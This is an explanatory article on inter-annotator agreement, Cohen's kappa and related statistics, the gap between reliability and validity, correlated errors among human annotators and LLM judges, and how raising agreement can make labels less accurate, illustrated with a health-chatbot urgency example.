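# Annotator agreement and ground truth that reflects real use

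## What agreement measures and what it leaves out

Labelling means sorting the items in a dataset into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam. Developers train AI systems on labelled items and test them by counting how often their answers match the labels. The people or models that do the labelling are called annotators. When several annotators label the same item, the team has to choose one answer to store as the reference label. This step is called adjudication, and a common method is a majority vote. Many teams also measure how often their annotators agree, and treat high agreement as a sign that the labels are right.

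Suppose a company runs a health chatbot and wants its software to pick out urgent messages, meaning those from people who need medical care that day. Three staff members each label the same 400 messages as urgent or not urgent. They agree on every message and mark half of them urgent. The software's labels differ from theirs on 24 of the 400 messages, an error rate of 6%.

The unanimity is good evidence that another three people with the same training and instructions would probably produce much the same labels. It doesn't show whether the 200 "urgent" senders really needed care that day, or whether these 400 messages resemble the ones that arrive on an ordinary day, and nobody has checked either.

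This is easy to miss because people use the phrase "ground truth" in two senses. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) note in *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* that in remote sensing it has meant "information obtained by direct measurement at ground level" since the 1960s, as opposed to someone's reading of an image from far above. In machine learning it commonly means a dataset that people treat as true. So ground truth for the chatbot could mean the senders' actual medical need or the 400 stored labels.

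A answer can disagree with a dataset's label and still be correct in real use, without anyone noticing. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used dataset that labels each mushroom edible or poisonous. Its makers labeled every mushroom of unknown edibility "poisonous", and no record survives of which ones they were. Software that classifies one of these mushrooms as edible is marked wrong even if the mushroom is safe to eat.

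Högberg and colleagues go further and argue that every ground truth is a construction, since somebody chose what to observe, which categories to use and who would apply them. That is fair, and for some categories, such as whether a reply is polite, there may be no single fact behind the labels. Urgency in the sense above is an easier case because the sender either needed care that day or did not, even if it is hard to find out which.

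### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the number of items on which two annotators gave the same label divided by the total number of items. For any two of the three staff, it is 400 out of 400, or 100%. However, percent agreement also counts matches that happen by chance. Two people who label every message by tossing a coin will agree on about half of them.

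Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes the luck out:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is percent agreement written as a fraction. Expected agreement is the share of matches that two annotators would reach if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. It is calculated by multiplying the two annotators' rates for each label and adding up the products. Kappa's numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved, and its denominator is the most they could have achieved. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when annotators match less often than expected by chance. Each of the chatbot staff marked half the messages urgent, so expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1.

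Kappa depends heavily on prevalence, the share of items that belong to a class. Two annotators who agree on 360 of 400 messages (90%) have a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 if each marks half the messages urgent. If each marks only 5% urgent, kappa falls to about −0.05, because the agreement expected by chance is already 90.5%.

| | Each marks 200 urgent | Each marks 20 urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Both say urgent | 180 | 0 |
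| Both say not urgent | 180 | 360 |
| Only one says urgent | 40 | 40 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the right-hand column, expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. Kappa is negative because the annotators never marked the same message as urgent. Each marked 20 messages and they disagreed on 40, so all 360 of their agreements are on messages that neither marked urgent.

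Kappa measures agreement between two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of them and allows graded scales and missing labels. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement.

The extreme case in the right-hand column does occur in practice. In *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), annotators labelled climate claims by the type of disinformation they contained. They used one rare label, for claims that blame warming on factors such as aerosols or land use, only 12 times and never twice on the same claim. Alpha for that label was −0.003. Kappa between pairs of annotators across all the labels ran from 0.747 to 0.819, so a reader could not have detected the rare label's failure from the overall scores.

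Small differences in raw agreement can also accompany large differences in kappa. For *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), two annotators labelled texts that language models had written. They agreed 239 times out of 240 (99.6%) on whether a text about bushfires put an unsupported number on a cause, and kappa was 0.798. They agreed slightly less often on answers about capital cities, 656 times out of 660 (99.4%), but kappa was 0.988. A single disagreement can lower kappa as much as it did for the bushfire texts only if all but two or three of those texts fell into one category.

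Some statisticians see a low kappa alongside high raw agreement as a fault in kappa and call it the "kappa paradox". James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, lists an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates expected agreement differently and is more stable when one class dominates. For the right-hand column, AC1 is about 0.89. The same 800 labels therefore score −0.05 or 0.89 depending on the formula, so a team can choose the one that gives the better score. For the chatbot, kappa seems much closer to what matters, since the whole job is to find the urgent messages. *ClimateCheck 2026* also has a simpler remedy, positive agreement, which is the share of the two annotators' "urgent" marks that the other annotator matched. It is 0.9 in the left-hand column and 0 in the right.

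Agreement scores also have no principled pass mark. On a 1977 scale that researchers still cite, a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything above that is "almost perfect". Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, call such boundaries arbitrary and say they have no theoretical foundation.

### Reliability and validity

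All of these coefficients measure reliability, which is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result. They don't measure validity, which is whether the measurement captures what it is meant to capture. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly reliable but useless.

Chen and colleagues measured both stability and sensitivity in LLM judges, which are language models that label or grade the output of other systems. They tested seven judges in four subject areas on whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits to the text, such as a change of register, should have left the verdict alone. Other small edits should have changed it, such as turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time after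 the harmless edits, but changed it only 31.9% of the time after the edits that mattered. Chen and colleagues also prove that a judge's stability sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on its sensitivity to real changes. For example, a judge that always returns the same verdict scores 100% on stability and zero on sensitivity.

The 31.9% figure warrants caution because, unlike the proof, it relies on a standard of truth that rests partly on agreement. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict, and the study tested their decisions by requiring an agreement rate of at least 0.75.

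In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare pairs of answers in both orders, and had 16 of them repeat the comparisons several times. Two models from 2025, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, with reliability above 0.95. Yet both favoured an answer based on whether it came first or second, departing from an even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points respectively. They made the same mistake every time, and that consistency raises a reliability score.

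*Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers et al., 2026) gives the example of annotators who label student engagement by looking for raised hands. The annotators may agree very well, but software trained on their labels will miss students who are quietly paying attention.

Labels with high agreement are often right, but the agreement score doesn't show how many are, so someone has to check them. For *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a dataset of citations that misreport their sources, an expert reviewed labels on which two annotators had already agreed. The expert confirmed all of them in one part of the data and 83.3% in the other. The second figure comes from a sample of 15 citations, so it reflects only one or two bad labels.

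### The label gap and the population gap

The company with the chatbot wants to know how often its software will be wrong about real patients, but it only has a 6% error rate on 400 messages. It helps to write down how these differ.

Let P be the deployment population, all the messages the chatbot will receive, each counted as often as it occurs. Let Q be the dataset of 400. Let y* be whether the sender actually needed care that day, and let y′ be the reference label. The company wants to know the error rate error(P, y*), but it measured error(Q, y′).

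Now imagine a third number, error(P, y′). This is the error rate the company would find if its three staff labelled every message that ever came in and it scored the software against those labels. Nobody will do that, but the number is well defined, and subtracting it and adding it back splits the difference exactly:

error(P, y*) − error(Q, y′) = [error(P, y*) − error(P, y′)] + [error(P, y′) − error(Q, y′)]

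- **Label gap:** error(P, y*) − error(P, y′). The messages stay the same and the answer key changes from the staff's labels to the truth.
- **Population gap:** error(P, y′) − error(Q, y′). The answer key stays the same and the messages change from the 400 in the dataset to everything the chatbot receives.

Suppose the software's error rate is 6% on the test but 10% on all incoming messages, scored against the labels the staff would give, perhaps because real messages are shorter and vaguer. The population gap is then 4 points. Suppose also that the staff would mislabel 5% of incoming messages. Only these messages contribute to the label gap, because on the rest the software gets the same score whether it is compared with the staff's labels or the true ones. On 4% of all messages, the software repeats the staff's mistake and is scored as correct. On the other 1%, it is right but is scored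 as wrong. The label gap is therefore 4 − 1 = 3 points, and the true error rate is 10 + 3 = 13%, more than double what the company measured.

Either gap can be negative. If the staff had picked unusually difficult messages for the test, the population gap would be negative and might cancel a positive label gap of the same size. The test score would then be accurate by accident, and fixing only one of the problems would make it inaccurate.

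Survey statisticians long ago made a similar distinction in their Total Survey Error framework, which *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) describes. The framework separates measurement errors, where recorded values differ from the true values, from representation errors, where the makeup of the data differs from that of the target population.

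*New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. This distinction accounts for sampling error. With 400 messages, a measured 6% could easily be two points off even if the company had picked the messages at random from P. But the wider universe contains questions similar to the benchmark's, so if the benchmark's questions are unlike the ones users ask, the wider universe will be unlike them too.

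In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) give the decomposition closest to the two-gap identity. They divide the difference between benchmark and deployment performance into parts, one for each assumption that fails, and warn that the size of each part depends on the order in which the assumptions are relaxed. Order matters here too. Using error(Q, y*) as the intermediate step instead, which means comparing labels with the truth on the 400 messages before changing the messages, would give the same total but generally different sizes for the two gaps.

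Kappa is calculated only from the labels that annotators gave to the items in Q, so it can stay the same while either gap changes. The formula doesn't include the true states or the software's answers, though both gaps depend on the software's answers. If all 1,200 of the staff's labels stayed the same, but half of the "urgent" senders only wanted a repeat prescription and the staff would misread incoming messages in the same way, kappa would still be 1 and the label gap could be enormous. If the labels stayed the same and the company launched the chatbot in a new country, kappa would still be 1, but the population gap would depend on the new patients.

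Low agreement is more informative than high agreement. If two annotators give a message different labels and only one label can be true, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement on 10% of messages therefore means that their average error rate is at least 5%. Full agreement is consistent with any error rate from zero to 100%. To conclude from agreement that the labels are true, a team must also assume, roughly, that its annotators do not make the same mistakes.

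Better reliability statistics do not show whether a judge is correct. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a much fuller account of reliability than kappa does, dividing the variation in scores among test items, prompt wording, choice of judge and other sources. It still treats the judge's correctness as a validity question, which a team needs outside ground-truth data to answer.

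### Why teams pursue agreement anyway

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, August 2026) suggests that many teams that rely on agreement know it is not the same as correctness. The paper draws on a review of 132 publications on annotation quality and on interviews, held in November and December 2025, with ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams, nine of them as managers. The interviewees were all in North America and half worked on legal material, and the paper does not present this small group as representative.

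Most of the managers calculated agreement and tried to get it high. Four of the ten interviewees acknowledged that high agreement does not necessarily mean high correctness.

Managers used agreement mainly because they felt they needed a high figure for third parties to accept their labels as valid. One interviewee described "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing. Agreement is also easy to calculate, since it requires only more than one label per item. True values are rarely available for comparison because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, a team that had them for every item would not need annotators.

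Eight of the ten informally checked whether some of the labels seemed right, but they did not document or publish what they found.

Klie and colleagues found the same preference on a larger scale. Among papers that introduced text datasets and used human annotators, 52% reported agreement. Only 18% reported an error rate, which requires someone to check a sample of the finished labels and count the wrong ones. These papers date from 2022 or earlier, and the count misses any checks they didn't report. Still, agreement clearly takes less effort to measure. For the chatbot company, calculating a kappa would take a few days of extra reading, while finding out what the 400 senders turned out to need would mean tracing them.

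## How annotators come to share the same mistake

If each item has one right answer and two annotators disagree on a share d of items, their average error rate is at least d/2, as in the earlier example of 10% disagreement and 5% error. When there are only two possible labels, such as urgent and not urgent, the relation is exact:

average error rate = d/2 + s

Here s is the share of items that both annotators get wrong, and d is the share on which they disagree. A team can count d from its labels but not s, because two people who are both wrong about a yes-or-no question give the same answer, just as they do when they are both right. High agreement means that d is small, but s is still unknown.

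The d/2 limit applies to the annotators' own labels, but a team can make something better from them. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated pairs of noisy annotators whose kappa with each other averaged only 0.16. Software trained on their labels reached a kappa of about 0.35 with the annotators. Mistakes that differ from person to person tend to cancel out, so shared mistakes are the greater worry.

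### Independent and shared errors

Agreement is good evidence of accuracy if errors are independent, meaning that one annotator's mistake on an item doesn't make the other more likely to get it wrong. Suppose two annotators each mislabel 5% of messages. With independent errors, both are right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of messages and both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. A team that knew only the 90.5% could calculate the 5% error rate, provided it also assumed that its annotators are right more often than wrong. But if the two make identical mistakes, they agree on 100% of messages whatever their error rate.

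Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The two error rates are p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. They use it for pairs of language models that judge false claims, but it holds for any two annotators. For a pair with 5% error each, it gives these results on yes-or-no items:

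| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Agreement | Share of agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 90.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.4 | 2.15% | 94.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 5% |

The annotators are equally accurate in every row. Agreement rises only because their mistakes coincide more often, so the labels they agree on become less likely to be correct.

Shared mistakes do the most damage when a team relies on several annotators to catch one another's errors. If three annotators each mislabel 5% of messages and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.05³ = 0.0125% of messages, and their majority vote is wrong on about 0.7%. Suppose instead that the chatbot company's guidelines tell staff to mark every request for a repeat prescription as not urgent, and that 4% of all messages are such requests from people who have run out of insulin or another medicine they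 need that day. If all three annotators follow the rule, they all mislabel those requests, so all three are wrong on at least 4% of messages, 320 times the rate with independent errors.

If the annotators also make independent mistakes on 5% of the other messages, each person's error rate rises from 5% to 8.8%, and the majority vote's rises from 0.7% to 4.7%. Any two of them agree slightly more often, on 90.9% of messages instead of 90.5%. Hiring ten more people who follow the same guidelines wouldn't correct the shared mistakes.

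### Where shared mistakes come from

The insulin rule is clear but wrong. Vague instructions can also mislead people. Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators may all read an ambiguous instruction the same way, share a misunderstanding of the concept, or apply the same flawed assumption.

Instructions may also leave out something everyone needs to know. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave several AI judges written criteria for scoring essays by people learning English. The human labels put 36.3% of scores in the top two levels. One group of judges, which included three LLMs from different companies, put at most 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. They call this explanation exploratory, and it doesn't fit the fact that another model given the same criteria was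 about as accurate as the human raters.

Annotators with similar training can share a mistake that appears nowhere in the guidelines. Three nurses from one clinic may all have learned to discount the same symptom. In *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015), Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues model this by supposing that annotators learn from hidden "teachers". Annotators with the same teacher tend to make the same errors, so a large panel may contain only a few separate sources of information. In real data from a competition to find DNA mutations, which drew more than 100 programs from laboratories around the world, they found groups of programs with strongly dependent errors.

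Discussing a message before labelling it has a similar effect. If three staff talk over a difficult message and then each write down the conclusion, the dataset contains three labels that reflect one shared opinion. Discussion can correct slips as well as spread mistakes, so the label may well be better. But the agreement score is calculated as if the three labels were independent evidence.

### Suggestions from a model

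Many teams now ask a language model to propose labels and have people check them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, an experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, people read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and tagged each with whichever of 20 themes applied. Some saw no suggestions, some saw a list of GPT-4's tags below the text, and some saw a form with those tags already highlighted. Five people labelled each excerpt under each condition.

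All five annotators agreed on only 8% of GPT-4's proposed tags when they worked without suggestions, and on 38% when the tags were already highlighted. The share accepted by at least three annotators, enough for a majority vote, rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19 when annotators saw GPT-4's list.

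GPT-4 also seemed to get better at the task. Schroeder and colleagues scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its tags that were right with the share of the right tags that it found. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions, although its tags were the same both times. A company that built its test set this way would greatly overestimate the model that made the suggestions. It might not save time either. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though those who saw suggestions also had to rate them.

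These themes are a matter of interpretation, so the experiment shows that the labels moved towards GPT-4's, but not that they got worse. An older experiment, *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), comes closer to testing quality. Trained students marked the grammar of 360 sentences, either from scratch or by correcting the output of one of two programs. One of the programs, Turbo, scored 82.3% against the labels made from scratch, 84.4% against corrections of the other program's output, and 89.2% against corrections of its own. Turbo scored higher against the other program's corrected output than against the labels made from scratch, so the students had also accepted mistakes or habits that the two programs shared.

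Other students then compared the versions wherever they differed, without knowing which was which. They preferred the labels made from scratch to the Turbo-based ones 62% to 64% of the time. The preference was weaker, at 52% to 58%, where both programs had proposed the same label and a student had approved it. Some of those shared proposals were probably right.

A simple precaution is to hide the model's answer until the annotator has recorded their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this when labelling what texts reveal about their speakers. The model's answer can still be useful afterwards. Among the cases that an expert re-examined, the original annotators had often found only about half of the texts that belonged in a category, and the model had found some that they missed.

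### Language models that make the same mistakes

A team might instead use several models as annotators and hope that their errors differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using a public leaderboard where 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

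Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Shared errors distort scores when one model grades another, because an LLM judge that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

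Some of this overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same error, and this would happen most often with accurate models. Mistakes in the key probably don't explain all of the overlap, because Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between different models' errors on simple factual statements with almost no labelling mistakes.

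Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found that choosing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted. They used simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher across families than within them. The formula above also depends on the models' individual error rates, which matter at least as much as the correlation.

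Asking one model the same question many times doesn't produce independent votes either. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that a model can agree with itself because of a memorised shortcut or a preference for answers in a certain position.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

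Rao and Callison-Burch found much the same with models from late 2026. They compared three LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Despite this difference in design, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven datasets with graded scales.

Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of those seven datasets. The LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For Decider, a similar model from the company Perplexity, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Errors in the human labels may partly explain this. Six of the datasets had several human raters per item, and those raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 items behind Jev's errors.

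### Nine judges and about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information a panel of LLM judges provides. The panel had nine models dating from 2024 or 2025, made by seven companies. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

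Kohli listed which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors. The mean over the 36 pairs was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

Here k is the number of judges. Averaging k independent measurements divides their random variation by k. If the measurements are correlated, averaging removes less of that variation, and the formula gives the number of independent measurements that would remove the same amount. Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are uncorrelated and as one vote if their errors are identical. Kohli's panel comes to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same mean correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

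The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. When Kohli simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes, their majority vote was right about 94% of the time.

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, only about 0.02% of unanimous labels would have been wrong, which is much less than one item.

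Kohli found similar results when varying the test. Two other datasets of sentence pairs gave 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes. Changing the prompt's wording or the label order made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94. The two judges with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

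However, Kohli's reference labels are just the most common answers among 100 people, so if most of them made a mistake, a judge with the right answer is marked wrong. On 51 items, all nine judges were marked wrong, and on 22 of those, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" answer. But unclear items can't explain the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. It had 1.99 on a separate task with fixed correct answers, choosing the better of two responses.

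People did better on the same measure, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but the comparison probably favors them. Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pool of 100 rather than following a real panel, which is more like asking ten strangers than asking three colleagues with the same training. The reference labels also came from the same people, so a mistake that most of them shared would never count as an error.

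### Inferring accuracy from agreement

If some annotators are better than others, it makes sense to give their votes more weight. But a team without true labels doesn't know who is better. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate this from the annotators' labels alone, and teams still use it. It usually starts from something like a majority vote and then repeats two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out:

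- Treat the current best guesses as the truth, and estimate how often each annotator gives each label to items of each true class.
- Use those error rates to weigh the votes again, and update the probability of each possible true label for every item.

The process ends when the estimates stop changing. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes it as "a popularity contest for labels", because annotators who agree with their peers get high accuracy estimates.

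When annotators' errors are independent, it is sensible to judge annotators by how well they agree with each other. As Jaffe and colleagues explain, the labels of someone who guesses at random don't correlate with anyone else's. If two annotators' labels are strongly correlated, both must tend to follow the truth, unless both are reliably wrong. Dawid–Skene can then work very well. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators of differing quality, with error rates that depended on an item's true class and three labels per item. Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for a majority vote.

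This reasoning fails when annotators share errors. Suppose five staff label the 400 chatbot messages. Three follow the faulty prescription rule and mislabel 16 messages from people who need medicine that day. The other two ignore the rule and label those 16 correctly, and all five label the other 384 correctly. The three form the majority on the 16 messages, so Dawid–Skene estimates that they are 100% accurate and the other two are 96% accurate, when the reverse is true. It then gives the two even less weight and assigns high probability to the wrong labels for those 16 messages.

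The method also failed on Kohli's main dataset, where it was right on 70.7% of items, while the simple majority vote was right on 72.0%. Even weights that Kohli calculated from the correct answers reached only 72.2%. Across four datasets, the methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of the simulated independent judges.

Adding judges doesn't necessarily fix the mistakes they share. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove that methods which assume independence can keep getting a fixed share of labels wrong however many judges a team adds, even if every judge is better than chance, because these methods count repeated errors as fresh evidence. Their own method, which allows for correlation, beat the older ones on three real datasets. Such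 methods seem worth trying, but they can be fragile. When Kohli weighted judges to offset their correlations, accuracy rose from 92.7% to 94.1% on one dataset and fell from 88.7% to 86.2% on another.

Methods of this kind need some differences between annotators. If every annotator follows the same hidden source, the labels look the same whether that source is the truth or a shared misunderstanding. Jaffe and colleagues note this limit in their own model.

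Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared mistakes that needs no true labels. A team asks each annotator separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether 61 is smaller than 72. If two annotators each accept both claims, they share a mistake, because one of the claims must be false. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' answers, depending on the dataset. It misses every case where both annotators accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no other calculation from the same answers can guarantee a higher minimum for shared errors unless the team knows or assumes something about which claims are true.

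## How efforts to raise agreement can make labels less true

A team can raise its agreement score without making any label more accurate. It can change the items in the dataset, the answers annotators may give, or the guidelines on what to look for. These changes have legitimate uses, but they can also widen the label gap or the population gap while the score improves.

### Dropping disputed items

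The quickest way to raise agreement is to delete the items that annotators disagreed on. Suppose the chatbot company draws 1,000 incoming messages at random, and its staff disagree about 150 of them. The company then asks all the senders what they needed, and scores both its own software and a rival product against their answers.

| | Messages | Errors, own software | Errors, rival |
|---|---|---|---|
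| Staff agreed | 850 | 34 (4%) | 51 (6%) |
| Staff disagreed | 150 | 45 (30%) | 15 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 79 (7.9%) | 66 (6.6%) |

If the company deletes the disputed messages, agreement on the remaining 850 is 100% and the software's measured error rate falls from 7.9% to 4%, even though the software is no better. The remaining answers are all true, so there is no label gap. The 3.9-point drop is entirely a population gap, because the test no longer contains the kind of message that staff find hard, which will still make up about 15% of real messages.

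Deleting the disputed messages also reverses the ranking. The rival makes fewer errors across all 1,000 messages but more on the 850 that remain, so the company would keep the worse product. None of this would happen if software did equally well on disputed and undisputed messages, but messages that confuse people probably often confuse software too.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) points out that deleting disputed items from training data also wastes data. Plank cites a 2015 study in which training only on high-agreement items could make software perform worse.

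Some teams remove annotators instead of items. Removing those who agree least with their colleagues excludes people who differ from the majority, even when they are right. The first people removed would be the two staff who ignored the faulty prescription rule.

### Merging categories and lengthening the unit

Merging two categories cannot lower percent agreement, because labels that matched before still match. Kappa usually also rises if annotators often confused the two.

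Suppose two of the chatbot staff sort the same 400 messages, and each labels 50 "emergency", 50 "same day" and 300 "can wait". They agree on all 300 "can wait" messages but on only half of the other 100. Percent agreement is 87.5% and kappa is 0.69, which many teams would accept. If the company merges "emergency" and "same day" into "urgent", percent agreement rises to 100% and kappa to 1.

But the staff agreed on those 100 messages no more often than if they had tossed coins. There was no evidence that they could recognise an emergency, and the merger hides this. That matters a great deal if the software will decide when to call an ambulance, but not if the company only wants to know who needs care that day.

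If the categories form a scale, a team can keep them all and count near misses as smaller disagreements. In an example from *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, from sure loser to likely winner. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 when every mismatch counted equally and 0.76 when it accounted for the order of the ratings, because most disagreements were only one step apart.

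A team can also enlarge the unit that annotators label, for example from a sentence to a paragraph. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had worked on labelling gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, such as remarks that hypersexualise women. People in court interrupt one another so often that the team couldn't easily decide whether an exchange contained one such remark or three. The team switched to longer stretches of text to raise agreement.

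The team then no longer recorded how often a remark was repeated within an exchange. If an exchange referred three times to a woman wanting sex, the interviewee explained, "we've only coded it once, instead of coding it three times". The interviewee thought this was a real loss, since hearing a claim five times has more impact than hearing it once. Two trials with ten such exchanges each would get the same total, even if one contained 10 remarks and the other 50.

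A longer unit is harmless when annotators disagree only about where something begins and ends. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas and colleagues describe a tutoring session in which a student answers 17u when the correct answer is −17u. One annotator marks an error at the student's answer and at the on-screen message two seconds later. The other marks it at the message and at the tutor's "Not quite". They disagree on two of the three lines, though both noticed the same mistake. Someone who wants to count mistakes loses nothing by treating the three lines as one unit.

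### Removing "unsure" and forcing one label

An "unsure" option tends to lower agreement, because people differ in how readily they use it. Removing it can raise agreement without making anyone more certain. Suppose all three chatbot staff tend to choose "not urgent" when in doubt. Without the "unsure" option, messages that would have received a mix of "unsure" and "not urgent" labels get "not urgent" from all three. This shared default can produce the same kind of shared error as a faulty guideline.

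Even when annotators can express doubt, the team may discard it during adjudication. Under a majority vote, a message that split three annotators two to one can get the same label as a message on which all three agreed. Three of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous, but they still needed a single label for the next step.

Other teams have annotators discuss each disagreement until they settle on an answer. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes a 2024 project in which two experts re-examined labels that language models had disputed, on tasks such as fact-checking. Kappa was 0.486 when the experts worked separately and 0.851 after they discussed their differences.

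The second figure was measured after discussion, so it mainly reflects the consensus these two experts reached. The 0.486 is a better guide to whether others would give the same answers, at least on cases as hard as these.

### Rewriting the guidelines until annotators converge

Revising guidelines is often the right response to disagreement. If some staff take "that day" to mean before midnight and others within 24 hours, the company should pick one meaning and state it in the guidelines. But a team can also end disagreement by replacing a hard question with an easy one.

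Suppose the company tries to end arguments about who needs care by telling its staff to mark a message urgent only if it mentions chest pain, bleeding or trouble breathing. The staff will then agree nearly all the time. But when someone writes that their father has been talking nonsense since breakfast, which could mean a stroke, all three will mark the message "not urgent".

Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, see this as a general risk in content analysis, the branch of social science that sorts texts into categories. They write that researchers respond to hard decisions by narrowing the instructions, and that forcing agreement no matter what risks "buying reliability at the cost of validity".

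Agreement rises whether a rewrite of the labeling rules is good or bad, so a team needs other evidence to judge the rewrite. It can check the new labels against some cases where it knows the true answer. It should also test the new rules on fresh items with people who didn't help write them, because staff who have spent a week arguing over 50 messages will agree about those 50 whatever the final wording.

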